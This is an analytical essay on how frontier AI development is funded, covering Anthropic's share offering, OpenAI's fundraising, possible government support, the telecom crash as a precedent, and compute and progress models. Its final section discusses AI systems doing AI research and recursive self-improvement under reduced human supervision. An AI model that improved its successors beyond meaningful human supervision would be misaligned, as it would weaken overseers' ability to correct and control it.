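Lenders have even less reason to fund the spending that GATE implies. Someone who lends at 8.5% receives 8.5% whether Anthropic does moderately well or automates half the economy, and may lose everything if it fails. The 10% chance of an enormous profit doesn't raise that lender's return, so the decision to lend depends on the chance of being repaid in the other 90% of cases. Shareholders do gain from extreme success, so money for a bet on wide automation has to come mainly from selling shares.

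### Anthropic sells its shares and OpenAI struggles

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company sold 956 million shares at $83 each, raising $79.4 billion, and existing shareholders sold another 24 million (Anthropic, 2026). Oreskovic (2026) reports in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that the price was above the planned range of $70 to $78 and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Banks could buy extra shares that would bring the proceeds to $92 billion. Seven partners also agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting stock, for a possible total of $118 billion.

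That is more than any company had raised in an initial public offering, and enough to buy chips and buildings for about 2.6 gigawatts outright at the prices in the Anthropic deals. But the seven partners include Google and Nvidia, which both sell AI chips, so some of the money comes from companies that profit when developers spend it.

The shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, although US stock indexes were at their lowest in seven months (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). They have since swung widely. On 4 December they rose 11% to $91.88 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*, 2026), so they had closed just below $83 the day before.

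OpenAI has found shareholders harder to persuade. *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company has had to lower both its funding target and its valuation. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on the same article, reports that it now seeks up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. It had secured about $11 billion by the start of December. One financial adviser said that no wealthy clients had shown interest.

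Investors may be objecting to OpenAI's price more than to AI. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, they would pay about $25 for each dollar of its annualized revenue. Anthropic's offering valued it at about $22 per dollar of revenue, though it has grown faster than OpenAI and roughly covers its costs. Anthropic's valuation was also below the $2 trillion that people had first expected. Shareholders evidently still provide very large sums, but they now distinguish developers whose revenue is keeping up with their spending from those whose revenue is not.

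OpenAI also plans to sell shares to the public, but not before 2027. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that Altman called September an "ill-advised moment to go public", though not because of market conditions. In November, Brockman said the company expected to be ready in 2027, and Faisal gives the first half of the year as the target. Until then, OpenAI depends on private investors and lenders, and the $11 billion it has secured is about as much as it lost in the third quarter.

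## Whether governments could pay instead

If shareholders and lenders stopped paying for larger models, governments could in principle fund them instead. The usual argument is that the United States and China would each rather spend public money than let the other lead in a technology with military uses. A model that helps to attack or defend computer networks might be worth its cost to a government even if customers never paid that much for it. The standard precedent is the space race. The SUFE Academic Newsletter (2025) recounts that Congress established NASA within months of the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957, and that by 1961 President Kennedy had committed the country to a Moon landing.

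So far the AI rivalry has produced little comparable state spending. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* describes the investment boom as almost uniquely American, with Chinese investment in software and information technology up only 20% in a year from a much lower base. If American developers lost their private funding, Congress would probably feel the most pressure to act once Chinese developers had nearly closed their seven-month lag. By then, frontier spending might already have been flat for months.

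### Six ways to pay

Governments can support AI in several ways, which differ in how much cash they pay and how much risk they take:

| Instrument | Real case | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Direct spending | Public share of the EU's planned AI gigafactories | about €10 billion |
| Loan guarantee | US Energy Department guarantee for rebuilding power lines, October 2025 | $1.6 billion |
| Tax relief | US tax credit for chip factories | 35% of the investment |
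| Equity stake | US government's 9.9% of Intel, August 2025 | $8.9 billion |
| Advance purchase | US Defense Department contracts with four AI developers, July 2025 | up to $200 million each |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Investment in xAI by Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's state fund | $3 billion |

Most of these sums are small compared with what developers spend. The full $800 million available under the Defense Department's four contracts would pay for about a week of Anthropic's compute. A government's promise to buy in advance can still help a developer more than its size alone would, because the developer can borrow against it.

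The U.S. government's stake in Intel brought the company no new public money, because the government took the shares in exchange for grants it had already awarded, mostly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* lists Intel among the government's holdings, which also include small mining firms. The government could take a stake in Nvidia next, but Tiarsmith (2026), in *Trump Says He "Stopped A Market Collapse"*, relays a report that President Trump has not raised the idea with the company.

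Tax relief could be much larger. OpenAI has asked the government to let data centres and their equipment qualify for manufacturing incentives, according to Tom's Hardware. Goldman Sachs expects just under $600 billion of AI investment in the United States in 2026. A 35% credit on all of it would cost about $210 billion a year, slightly more than the federal research budget. Companies would still have to find the other 65% first, so a credit can encourage hesitant private investors but cannot replace those who have left.

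### OpenAI and the federal backstop

The fiercest dispute so far has been about loan guarantees. On 27 October 2025 OpenAI wrote to the White House asking for grants, loans or loan guarantees to expand AI server, data-centre and grid capacity, according to Particle News. In early November Sarah Friar publicly suggested that a government "backstop" could help attract investment, given the uncertain lifespan of AI data centres. AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025) quotes her as saying that guarantees would "really drop the cost of the financing". OpenAI was then planning about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure.

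Friar withdrew the suggestion after an outcry. On 6 November Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, and said it had discussed them only for chip factories. That seems to conflict with Particle News's account of the letter. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had ruled out a federal bailout earlier that day. Unnamed officials repeated the refusal in Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, demanded details of any plan to support AI companies. In January 2026 she accused OpenAI of "privatizing profits" while the public covered its possible failures (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

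Friar's point about cost was true but minor, because even a large cut in interest rates lowers the yearly cost of a data centre only slightly. A guarantee would matter much more if lenders refused to lend without one.

A loan guarantee would also look cheap in the federal budget, because US rules record its expected cost instead of the full amount of the loan. Suppose the government guaranteed $600 billion of debt, roughly what Broadcom would have to cover for 20 gigawatts of chips on the terms of its first Anthropic deal. At the default risk implied by that deal's interest rates, the expected loss would be about $70 billion, or less if developers repay steadily, so Congress could support more than eight dollars of lending with each dollar it set aside. But any defaults would probably happen together, and if the chips then sold for half the debt, taxpayers would owe the remaining $300 billion.

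A year after the dispute, the government helps AI companies mainly by changing rules. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) distinguishes overt bailouts, such as cash and guarantees, from covert ones, such as looser regulation. It classes as covert a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November 2026 and the House has yet to vote on. The bill contains no explicit promise of public money, and "bailout" is a strong word for faster permits. Another of the paper's examples affects funding more directly. In the summer the Securities and Exchange Commission signalled that it would exempt certain data-centre debt from key rules, which makes it easier for banks to package the debt and sell it to other investors.

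### Gulf, Chinese and European money

Gulf states already put public money directly into frontier developers. Humain has a stake in xAI, and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In October 2025, MGX, BlackRock and other partners agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion, though only part of that was state money.

Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a country's savings, hold about $14.3 trillion worldwide. Paying for all the hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2026 would take a little over 5% of that. If the expenditure kept growing 70% a year, paying for it in 2028 would take about 15%. The funds would have to sell other assets to raise the money. Because they invest for profit, their managers would probably share the concerns that had made private investors leave.

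China's state funds pay mainly for chips. Its third national semiconductor fund, created in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion), and a national AI fund created in January 2025 has about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). The two funds will invest over several years, but together they hold less than the American hyperscalers spend in an average month. Local governments also subsidize computing. In 2025, Shanghai announced 600 million yuan ($84 million) of vouchers that companies can use to rent compute.

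The European Union opened bidding in July 2026 for up to seven AI gigafactories, data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission hopes €10 billion of public money will attract €20 billion from private investors (McNeil 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*), but only about €1 billion had been committed when bidding opened (Stan 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). The full €30 billion is about $34 billion, less than the $38 billion that one typical gigawatt site costs. In November 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen still described the plan in the same terms, and said Europe needs at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty as a whole (Xinhua 2026, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*).

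### The cost of replacing private investment

Spending on the Manhattan Project and on the Apollo programme each peaked at 0.4% of US GDP, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009). Fortune (2026) reported a February forecast that the hyperscalers would spend $646 billion in 2026, or about 2% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32 trillion. Analysts have since raised the forecast to $777 billion. The Conference Board's *Maintaining the US Lead in Science and Technology* puts all federal research and development at about $200 billion, or 3% of the federal budget, which implies a total budget of about $6.7 trillion.

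| Yearly spending | At today's GDP | Share of GDP | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | $130 billion | 0.4% | 1% |
| Apollo, peak year | $130 billion | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| A tenth of hyperscaler capital expenditure in 2026 | $78 billion | 0.24% | 1.2% |
| Half | $389 billion | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| All | $777 billion | 2.4% | 12% |

A government could therefore replace a tenth of the hyperscalers' spending with a programme smaller than Apollo. Replacing half would take a programme three times the size of Apollo, and replacing all of it would take one six times the size. These figures somewhat overstate the cost to the United States, since the companies also build abroad and spend some of the money on things other than AI.

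Governments would also have to keep paying year after year. Casey Dreier, a historian of space budgets, estimates that the whole American lunar effort cost $717 billion, scaled to the 2020 economy. Scaled to today's economy, that is about $1.1 trillion, roughly what analysts expect the hyperscalers to spend in 2027 alone. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) reports that analysts expect hyperscaler spending of about 3% of GDP in each year from 2027 to 2029.

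Keeping one frontier developer going is far cheaper than replacing the industry. If about 60% of OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 goes to research, a government could take over the research bill for $30 billion a year, less than a quarter of the $130 billion that would match Apollo's peak share of GDP. If the bill keeps tripling every year, an Apollo-sized budget could cover it for about sixteen months, or longer if customers paid part of it. After that, the developer's compute would grow more slowly unless the budget grew too.

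A government could also get more from chips that companies already own. If it made OpenAI and Anthropic pool their research compute, each would have access to roughly twice as much. That equals about eight months of growth in spending at the current rate. But the government could do this only once, and the two companies would have to share their secrets.

### Budgets, voters and delay

The US government could borrow the money, at least for a few years. It already runs a deficit of nearly $2 trillion a year, and paying for half of the hyperscalers' spending would increase that by about a fifth. Cutting other programmes to make room would be difficult, because Social Security is the largest federal programme (Congressional Research Service, 2026) and pensions, health care and interest together take up most of the budget.

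A bailout has opponents in both parties. Horowitz (2026), in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, reminds conservatives that the bank rescues of 2008 and 2009 helped start the Tea Party, a protest movement against government spending. From the left, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, argue that Democrats can build a lasting majority if AI companies fail, but only by refusing to rescue them. Opinion columns are weak evidence of what voters want. Still, a Democratic majority takes its seats in Congress in January 2027, and one of its leading members on banking has already objected to guarantees for OpenAI.

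Governments take time to fund even popular programmes. Apollo's spending peaked in 1966, nine years after Sputnik. The European Commission announced its gigafactories in February 2025 and opened the bidding seventeen months later. If a developer's compute spending triples each year, it rises almost fivefold in seventeen months, so a budget based on its needs at the announcement would be far too small when bidding opened. Procurement rules add to the delay because officials have to write specifications, compare offers and allow losing bidders to object. The chips they are buying will often soon be out of date.

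### What governments want in return

Public money comes with conditions, and some could drive private investors away sooner. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, describes board papers from a shareholder lawsuit about the government's stake in Intel. According to the papers, a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Congress had intended the grants to leave Intel's ownership unchanged, but the government used them to take shares.

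Several current proposals would give the state a share of AI companies without paying for it. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a report that Altman had suggested a 5% stake for public funds. At OpenAI's latest proposed valuation, a 5% stake would be worth about $62 billion, but OpenAI would receive no cash to buy chips. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants a US sovereign wealth fund to receive half the shares of the largest AI companies. Trump has also welcomed the idea of a public partnership in AI, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

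An investor who expects the state to take half the shares for nothing will value each remaining share at about half as much. A company that wants to raise $20 billion would then have to sell twice as many shares. If the state instead buys new shares at a fair price, their value doesn't fall in this way, because the company receives money for them. Investors cannot know in advance whether the state will pay, and the Intel case gives them reason to worry.

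Developers may care more about security control than about ownership. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic sought assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and later designated the company a supply-chain risk. If the Pentagon also paid for Anthropic's compute, the company would find it much harder to refuse such uses. A government might also keep the best models secret, which would protect a lead over rivals but give up the revenue that could help pay for the next generation.

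### Whether the money would reach the frontier

Most existing state programmes pay for national capacity, which often means running older models on domestic hardware. China's semiconductor fund is meant to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. Europe's gigafactories are supposed to train frontier models, but the plan spreads the chips across several countries. Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain are backing the largest sites (Haeck, 2026, *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*).

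If each gigafactory has 100,000 chips as fast as today's Blackwells, it will have the computing speed of about 240,000 H100s. That is less than a quarter of the speed of the largest single site in 2026, and all seven together would have less than half of what Meta plans for one site in January 2028. The Europeans could still train good models on them, especially with methods that others have published. But they would need far more chips, in one place or very well connected, to take over frontier development if American companies stopped.

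Governments have political reasons to spend this way, because a minister can point to a data centre at home that serves hospitals and universities, while a larger training run may take place in another region and produce a model that few voters notice. Of the six cases in the table of instruments, only the Saudi investment in xAI gives a frontier developer money it can spend freely on its next model. If private investors withdrew, state funding might therefore sustain AI research in many countries without keeping the largest training runs growing.

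### What governments do in emergencies

These obstacles would not stop a government that believed it faced an emergency. Congress approved $700 billion to rescue the banks on 3 October 2008, eighteen days after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, even though the House had rejected the first version of the bill. The same share of GDP today would be about $1.5 trillion, enough to pay for two years of hyperscaler spending at the 2026 rate. In March 2020, Congress passed a $2.2 trillion relief package two weeks after the president declared a national emergency over Covid-19.

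A financial rescue would probably not restart growth in frontier AI. Congress acted in 2008 to keep banks from failing and to protect the rest of the economy. A similar rescue after an AI crash would repay lenders and keep existing data centres running, but it would not give anyone a reason to order larger ones, particularly if the crash had happened because people thought there were already too many data centres.

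Rivalry between states is a better precedent for continued growth. Nintil's *US Federal R&D spending decline* cites an estimate that federal research spending peaked at nearly 2% of GDP in 1964, during the space race, compared with about 0.6% now. Returning to 2% and giving the whole increase to AI would provide about $450 billion a year, more than half of the hyperscalers' spending. If one developer received all of it, the money could cover, for about two and a half years, a research bill that starts at $30 billion and triples annually.

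A government could spend much more in a major war. Tunguz's *Just how much are we spending on AI?* puts American spending in the costliest year of the Second World War at $1.15 trillion in 2025 dollars. That is only slightly more than the hyperscalers' expected total for 2027, but the economy was much smaller during the war. The Manhattan Project took 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP, so federal spending must have been about 40% of GDP, compared with about 21% today. Raising it to the wartime share would add roughly $6 trillion a year, enough to keep the same research bill tripling for almost five years. A new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five years to build, so in a war economy the supply of chips would probably limit a developer's growth before the budget did.

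## What would happen to AI progress if funding stopped growing

Governments would probably not keep frontier spending growing once private investors had stopped, short of a wartime effort. The effect on AI progress would then depend on whether spending levelled off, as most analysts expect after 2027, or fell, as it did in telecommunications after 2000, or whether some developers failed and others bought what they had built. In each case, compute, research and new models would change more slowly than funding.

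### How far spending could fall and what would keep running

How far spending could fall depends on how much of it is funded with outside money at the time. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft would have had to cut their capital expenditure by about 12% to fund it entirely from operating cash flow. If Epoch AI's trends continue, the hyperscalers would have to halve theirs two years later, so spending could fall further the longer they borrow to sustain the boom.

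Even if funding halved, the world's stock of AI compute would keep growing. Suppose that annual sales of compute have been growing 2.5-fold a year, that chips last five years and that price-performance keeps improving 1.49-fold a year. The table shows the stock as a multiple of its size at the time funding changes.

| Spending on chips | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
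| Stays on trend | 2.5 | 16 | 98 |
| Levels off | 1.9 | 5.1 | 12 |
| Halves, then stays level | 1.4 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| Falls by 90%, then stays level | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The stock holds up because most chips in use are new, so few retire in the first years, and because each dollar buys a better replacement. Chip life matters most in the bottom row. If chips lasted only three years, a 90% cut would more than halve the stock by the third year.

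Owners would keep their chips running even at very low rents. On the terms of Anthropic's deals, a gigawatt costs about $10.7 billion a year, of which only $0.9 billion is for operating the site. The rest repays money already spent, so an owner does better renting the chips out at a tenth of their full cost than switching them off.

Cheaper compute would help some developers more than others. Remmelt (2025), in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, predicted that the AI bubble would most likely burst by 2027. Vladimir Nesov replied that a slump would mainly hurt cloud companies, which need years of rent to recover their building costs. Developers can cut research at short notice, he argued, and cheaper compute might make up for their losses. This argument is weaker now than it was in April 2025, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since committed to years of payments for compute. In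 a slump, a newcomer could rent at the lower price while they were still paying the old one.

Those contracts would also keep delivering new compute. Even if Anthropic signed no more contracts, its compute bill from late 2027 to 2030 would average nearly three times its rate in the third quarter of 2026, provided it could pay and its suppliers finished building. Some suppliers did not finish building in the telecommunications crash. Gerena's *Beyond the Turmoil* describes how the wireless company Teligent went bankrupt with its network incomplete because the capital markets had dried up.

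If spending levelled off, the same budget would gradually buy more chips. In the comments on *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov imagines a developer that spends $200 billion every two years on 5 gigawatts of data centres, $140 billion of it on computing hardware and $60 billion on everything else. Later it can put new chips into old buildings. He thinks it might slowly reach 10 gigawatts in the 2030s. This one-time gain would soften the slowdown behind his 22-year calculation.

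### How quickly research would slow

Researchers would still have all this compute. One commenter on Nesov's post made a "low confidence guess" that if developers froze both compute and hiring, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. The commenter gave reasons but no data. Developers need time to learn how to carry out much larger training runs and to find the data for them. Researchers experimenting on a fixed set of chips run out of easy discoveries gradually. And companies that are no longer rushing to expand can make better use of the people and chips they have. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, the commenter did not expect progress to look much slower until around 2031 or 2032.

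A simple calculation gives a shorter delay. If research effort has tripled every year with a return of 1, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, all the research done so far equals about eleven months of work at the current rate. If effort stopped growing, that total would double in about eleven months, and efficiency would then be improving half as fast as before. For the delay to last two or three years, companies would have to get much more out of the same staff and chips, perhaps by handing more research to AI.

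The slowdown could also be worse than either figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that without more compute, gains would depend more on algorithms. But better algorithms may themselves depend on growing compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that developers who kept scaling up saw efficiency improve tens of thousands of times over, while those with small models saw gains closer to those from better hardware. If progress in algorithms does depend on scaling up, a developer stuck at one scale would probably also find fewer new algorithms.

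Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what slower compute growth would do to the length of software tasks that AI can complete. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is task length as METR measures it, C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the algorithms and E is the compute for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how much harder new ideas become to find. When E grows steadily, A ends up growing at λ/β times the same rate. If F is also a power law, then

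growth rate of task length = constant × growth rate of R&D compute

OpenAI's record suggests a constant close to 1, because its R&D compute and the task length of its models grew at nearly the same rate up to 2025. Task length doubled about every seven months. Halving the growth rate of compute would lengthen the doubling time to 14 months. If spending on R&D compute stopped growing and only price-performance improved 1.49-fold a year, the doubling time would be about 21 months.

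Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's 2025 spending forecasts, which keep compute close to its trend until about 2028 and then slow down. In this scenario, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years late. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. The spending forecasts are out of date, and Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario "primarily illustrative". It also assumes slower growth rather than a complete stop, which would cause longer delays.

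Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law by comparing large and small models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in one family share the same algorithms, so compute should explain most of the difference between them. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after a correction for how the developers had balanced model size against data. The largest models fell slightly below the line. When they allowed for that bend, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven, though two families are weak evidence for so large a change.

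Their model also assumes that only experimental compute limits research, which rules out a software-driven intelligence explosion from the start. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. If compute growth halved while hiring continued, the growth of task length would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. The simple proportional rule also fails if compute shrinks, because it would then imply that algorithms get worse. AI models would keep improving slowly even after deep cuts, since developers don't forget what they have learned.

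### What developers would do to survive

A developer that cannot raise money can move compute from research to paying customers. Suppose a developer pays $12 billion a year for each gigawatt of compute, earns $25 billion a year from each gigawatt that serves customers, and needs a year of research compute from 1.2 gigawatts for its next model. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was about $25 billion per gigawatt serving customers, if 40% of its compute was used that way.

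| Share of compute serving customers | Revenue | Result after paying for compute | Left for research | Time to the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $10 billion | −$2 billion | 0.6 gigawatts | 2 years |
| 60% | $15 billion | +$3 billion | 0.4 gigawatts | 3 years |
| 80% | $20 billion | +$8 billion | 0.2 gigawatts | 6 years |

Moving a fifth of its chips to serving customers turns the developer's loss into a profit but delays its next model by a year. The developer also needs to sell 50% more at the same price, which would be hard in a slump when its rivals also had spare chips. If revenue fell below $20 billion for each gigawatt that serves customers, using 60% of its chips to serve them would no longer cover the developer's compute costs.

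The remaining research would probably change as well. *Finance and AI Timelines* argues that companies that depend on sales would work on products such as customer-service chatbots instead of a superhuman programmer, so progress would "inevitably be much slower". One of Remmelt's readers describes a feedback loop that could follow, in which models improve less, so investors hold back, developers cut costs, and models improve even less.

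Developers could also train new generations less often. If each generation needs three times the compute of the last, and compute grows only through better chips, a new generation would eventually arrive every two years and nine months instead of every year. But developers would have longer to sell each model, and a full year of sales would have more than paid for GPT-5. No developer can safely slow down alone, but if funding stopped growing for all of them, the leading models would all stay competitive for longer. Open-weight models would still keep catching up.

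Selling capacity is easiest while compute is scarce. xAI already rents some to Anthropic, but in a general slump many sellers would compete for few buyers. Two developers could instead merge, which would give their next model about twice the compute and let them stop paying for the same research twice.

If a developer failed anyway, another company would probably use its chips. Another of Remmelt's readers expects that Microsoft would absorb OpenAI, and Broadcom could take over Anthropic's largest chip lease. The world's compute would stay the same and the buyer would gain staff and models, so research could resume within months. There would be fewer competing releases, and the new owner might have paid so little that it could profit at prices that had ruined the old one. But Remmelt doubts that such a failure would stay isolated, because most developers depend on investors' belief in future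 returns and would lose funding together.

### What happened in telecommunications

In the late 1990s, American telecommunications companies built networks for a surge in internet traffic that investors thought would go on doubling every three months. It was actually doubling about once a year. Figures from USTelecom's *2023 Broadband Capex Report* (2024) and, for the last row, Advanced Television's *US ISPs invested nearly $90bn in 2024* (2025) show how investment rose and fell, before inflation:

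| Year | Investment by US broadband providers |
|---|---|
| 1996 | $55.1 billion |
| 1998 | $71.8 billion |
| 2000 | $118.1 billion |
| 2003 | $57.0 billion |
| 2013 | $76.0 billion |
| 2022 | $102.4 billion |
| 2024 | $89.6 billion |

Investment fell by 52% in three years. It did not pass its 1998 level again until 2013, and in 2024 it was still below the peak.

The builders' customers benefited from the crash. Gerena reports that a high-speed link between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000 and $194,000 in 2002. Global Crossing and Williams Communications, which owned long-distance networks, filed for bankruptcy. Buyers paid as little as "one cent on the dollar" for assets, according to one analyst. Caslon cites a transatlantic cable that cost $850 million to build and sold for $18 million. Companies such as US LEC of North Carolina used the cheap capacity to expand.

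Suppliers suffered most, with the shares of communications-equipment makers falling 86% between March 2000 and September 2001, a loss the Dallas Fed puts at $793 billion. Yet the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found no crash in telecommunications services, whose total revenue was still rising. Similarly, chip makers and data-centre owners could lose heavily while people use AI more than ever, but use can grow for years without anyone paying for a larger training run.

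Cheap leftover hardware would help AI for a much shorter time than leftover fibre helped the internet after the dot-com crash. Four years after that crash, 85–95% of the fibre laid in the 1990s was still unused (Fortune, 2025). The fibre remained usable, and *Seeing Double* (O'Trakoun, 2025) notes that demand eventually caught up, so the investment was not wasted. A chip left idle for four years would lose most of its useful life, and by then a dollar of new hardware would provide almost five times as much compute. Chips make up about three-quarters of the cost of a gigawatt in Anthropic's deals. Only the rest, mainly buildings and power connections, keeps its value anything like fibre does.

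Telecommunications companies were also building capacity that nobody used, whereas AI developers still want more chips than they can get. A glut on that scale would occur in AI only if demand fell short of expectations just as the data centres now under construction opened.

### How much a burst bubble would delay AI

A reader argued on the blog of Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that a crash would hurt AI more than the dot-com crash hurt the internet. AI progress depends on exponential growth in compute and in the number of researchers, which requires exponential growth in investment. Smartphones depended less on growing investment. In 2017 Apple held more than $250 billion in cash that it had no good way to invest.

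Todd agreed that a deep and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot. But he replied that share prices can crash without investment falling much, because the hyperscalers' other businesses bring in steady revenue. He added that compute growth for the next couple of years is "baked in" by past investment, and that new advances might attract fresh money before it runs out. The second point changed the reader's mind. Todd thought the first had weakened since he wrote the original post, because companies now borrow much more to pay for compute.

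Events in 2026 support both Todd's point and his doubt about it. The hyperscalers kept raising their spending despite the record fall in Alphabet's shares, but they now fund a much larger share of it with debt, so they depend more on lenders' confidence.

In *Bubble Bubble Toil and Trouble* (October 2025), Mowshowitz put the chance of a 20% fall in the Nasdaq lasting six months at about 25% over the next few years. He expected that such a fall would usually slow AI progress only slightly. One commenter questioned this because developers rely on raising huge sums for data centres and for people to produce training data. Another replied that the American or Chinese government could pay instead.

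These positions disagree less than they seem to, because one side is mostly thinking of falling share prices and the other of falling investment. The table of compute stocks above implies that if spending on chips halved and stayed there, the world would take five years to reach the compute that the old trend would have delivered in about two, a delay of about three years. If spending only levelled off, the delay after five years would be a little over two years. Both delays would keep growing for as long as spending stayed below its old trend. A fall in share prices that left spending on trend would not cause such a delay.

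Remmelt raises the possibility that a crash could even help research. Compute would be cheap for the three years or so that he expects the chips to last, and researchers free of pressure to ship products might look for designs that need less of it. Some probably would, but they would be using machines bought before the crash, and they would need investors again to train a much larger model with whatever they found.

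## Whether the money must come before or during a software-driven intelligence explosion

A funding stop would set back AI development most if it came before AI systems could do AI research themselves. If those systems can keep improving using the chips already installed, developers need investors' money mainly before that point. If the research keeps requiring more chips, developers also need money during the acceleration, and investors could end it by refusing to provide more.

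### How long the money is likely to last

Forecasts of when funding will flatten cluster around 2028. Analysts expect the hyperscalers' capital expenditure to stay roughly level after 2027, and if Epoch AI's trends continue, the size of the bond market would limit their borrowing around 2028 or 2029. But the stock of chips would keep growing for years after spending stopped rising. The table shows the world's AI compute as a multiple of its size at the end of 2026, using the same assumptions as the earlier estimates of compute after a funding stop.

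| Spending on chips | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on trend | 6.3 | 39 |
| Levels off after 2027 | 4.8 | 13 |
| Halves after 2027, then stays level | 3.5 | 7.5 |

If spending levels off, developers would have about three-quarters as much compute at the end of 2028 as they would if the trend continued, but only a third as much at the end of 2030. The shortfall would hardly affect a developer that automates its research by 2028.

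Missing that date by a little could cause a long delay. Under the rule that Whitfill and colleagues derived, the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months on the old compute trend, and about every 21 months when only better chips add compute. If models are two doublings short of automating research when the slowdown takes full effect, they would need three and a half years to get there instead of 14 months. If they are four doublings short, they would need seven years.

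### How close Anthropic thinks it is

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees at least a 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Anthropic has since told investors something similar, though less specific. In its amended prospectus of 2 November 2026, which Rijo quotes, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The definition comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, adds that Anthropic has not designated any current model as past the threshold and did not explain its evidence for expecting to reach it soon.

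The threshold concerns how much AI speeds up progress, so Anthropic could cross it while people still direct the research. According to Mowshowitz, the company claims it will lose to its rivals unless it closes the loop. But Anthropic also told investors that it does not expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build successive generations without meaningful human supervision, even if that becomes technically possible. Supervision requires human work, and if that work takes a large part of research spending, the acceleration may not sustain itself.

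Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence for a technical forecast because the company has two incentives to describe the threshold as near. Investors can sue a company that leaves out a known risk, so companies list many risks that never materialize. The prospect of automated research also gives investors a reason to buy the shares. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that critics were unconvinced when the company gave a similar warning in June.

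The company's own measurements are more informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares successive Claude models on several parts of the research job:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the company's new code written by Claude | low single digits (before February 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (November 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
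| How much faster Claude made the code that trains a small model | about 3 times (May 2025) | about 52 times (April 2026) |
| Chose a better next step than the researcher had | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

By October, Claude was writing 90% of its own code, according to *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (Ducellier, 2026). A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the training code in the third row four times faster, so Claude is much better than people at this task.

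The other rows are harder to interpret. Another copy of Claude judged success on the open-ended tasks. For the last row, Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, so the models only had to beat a choice that had turned out badly. The company says Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals.

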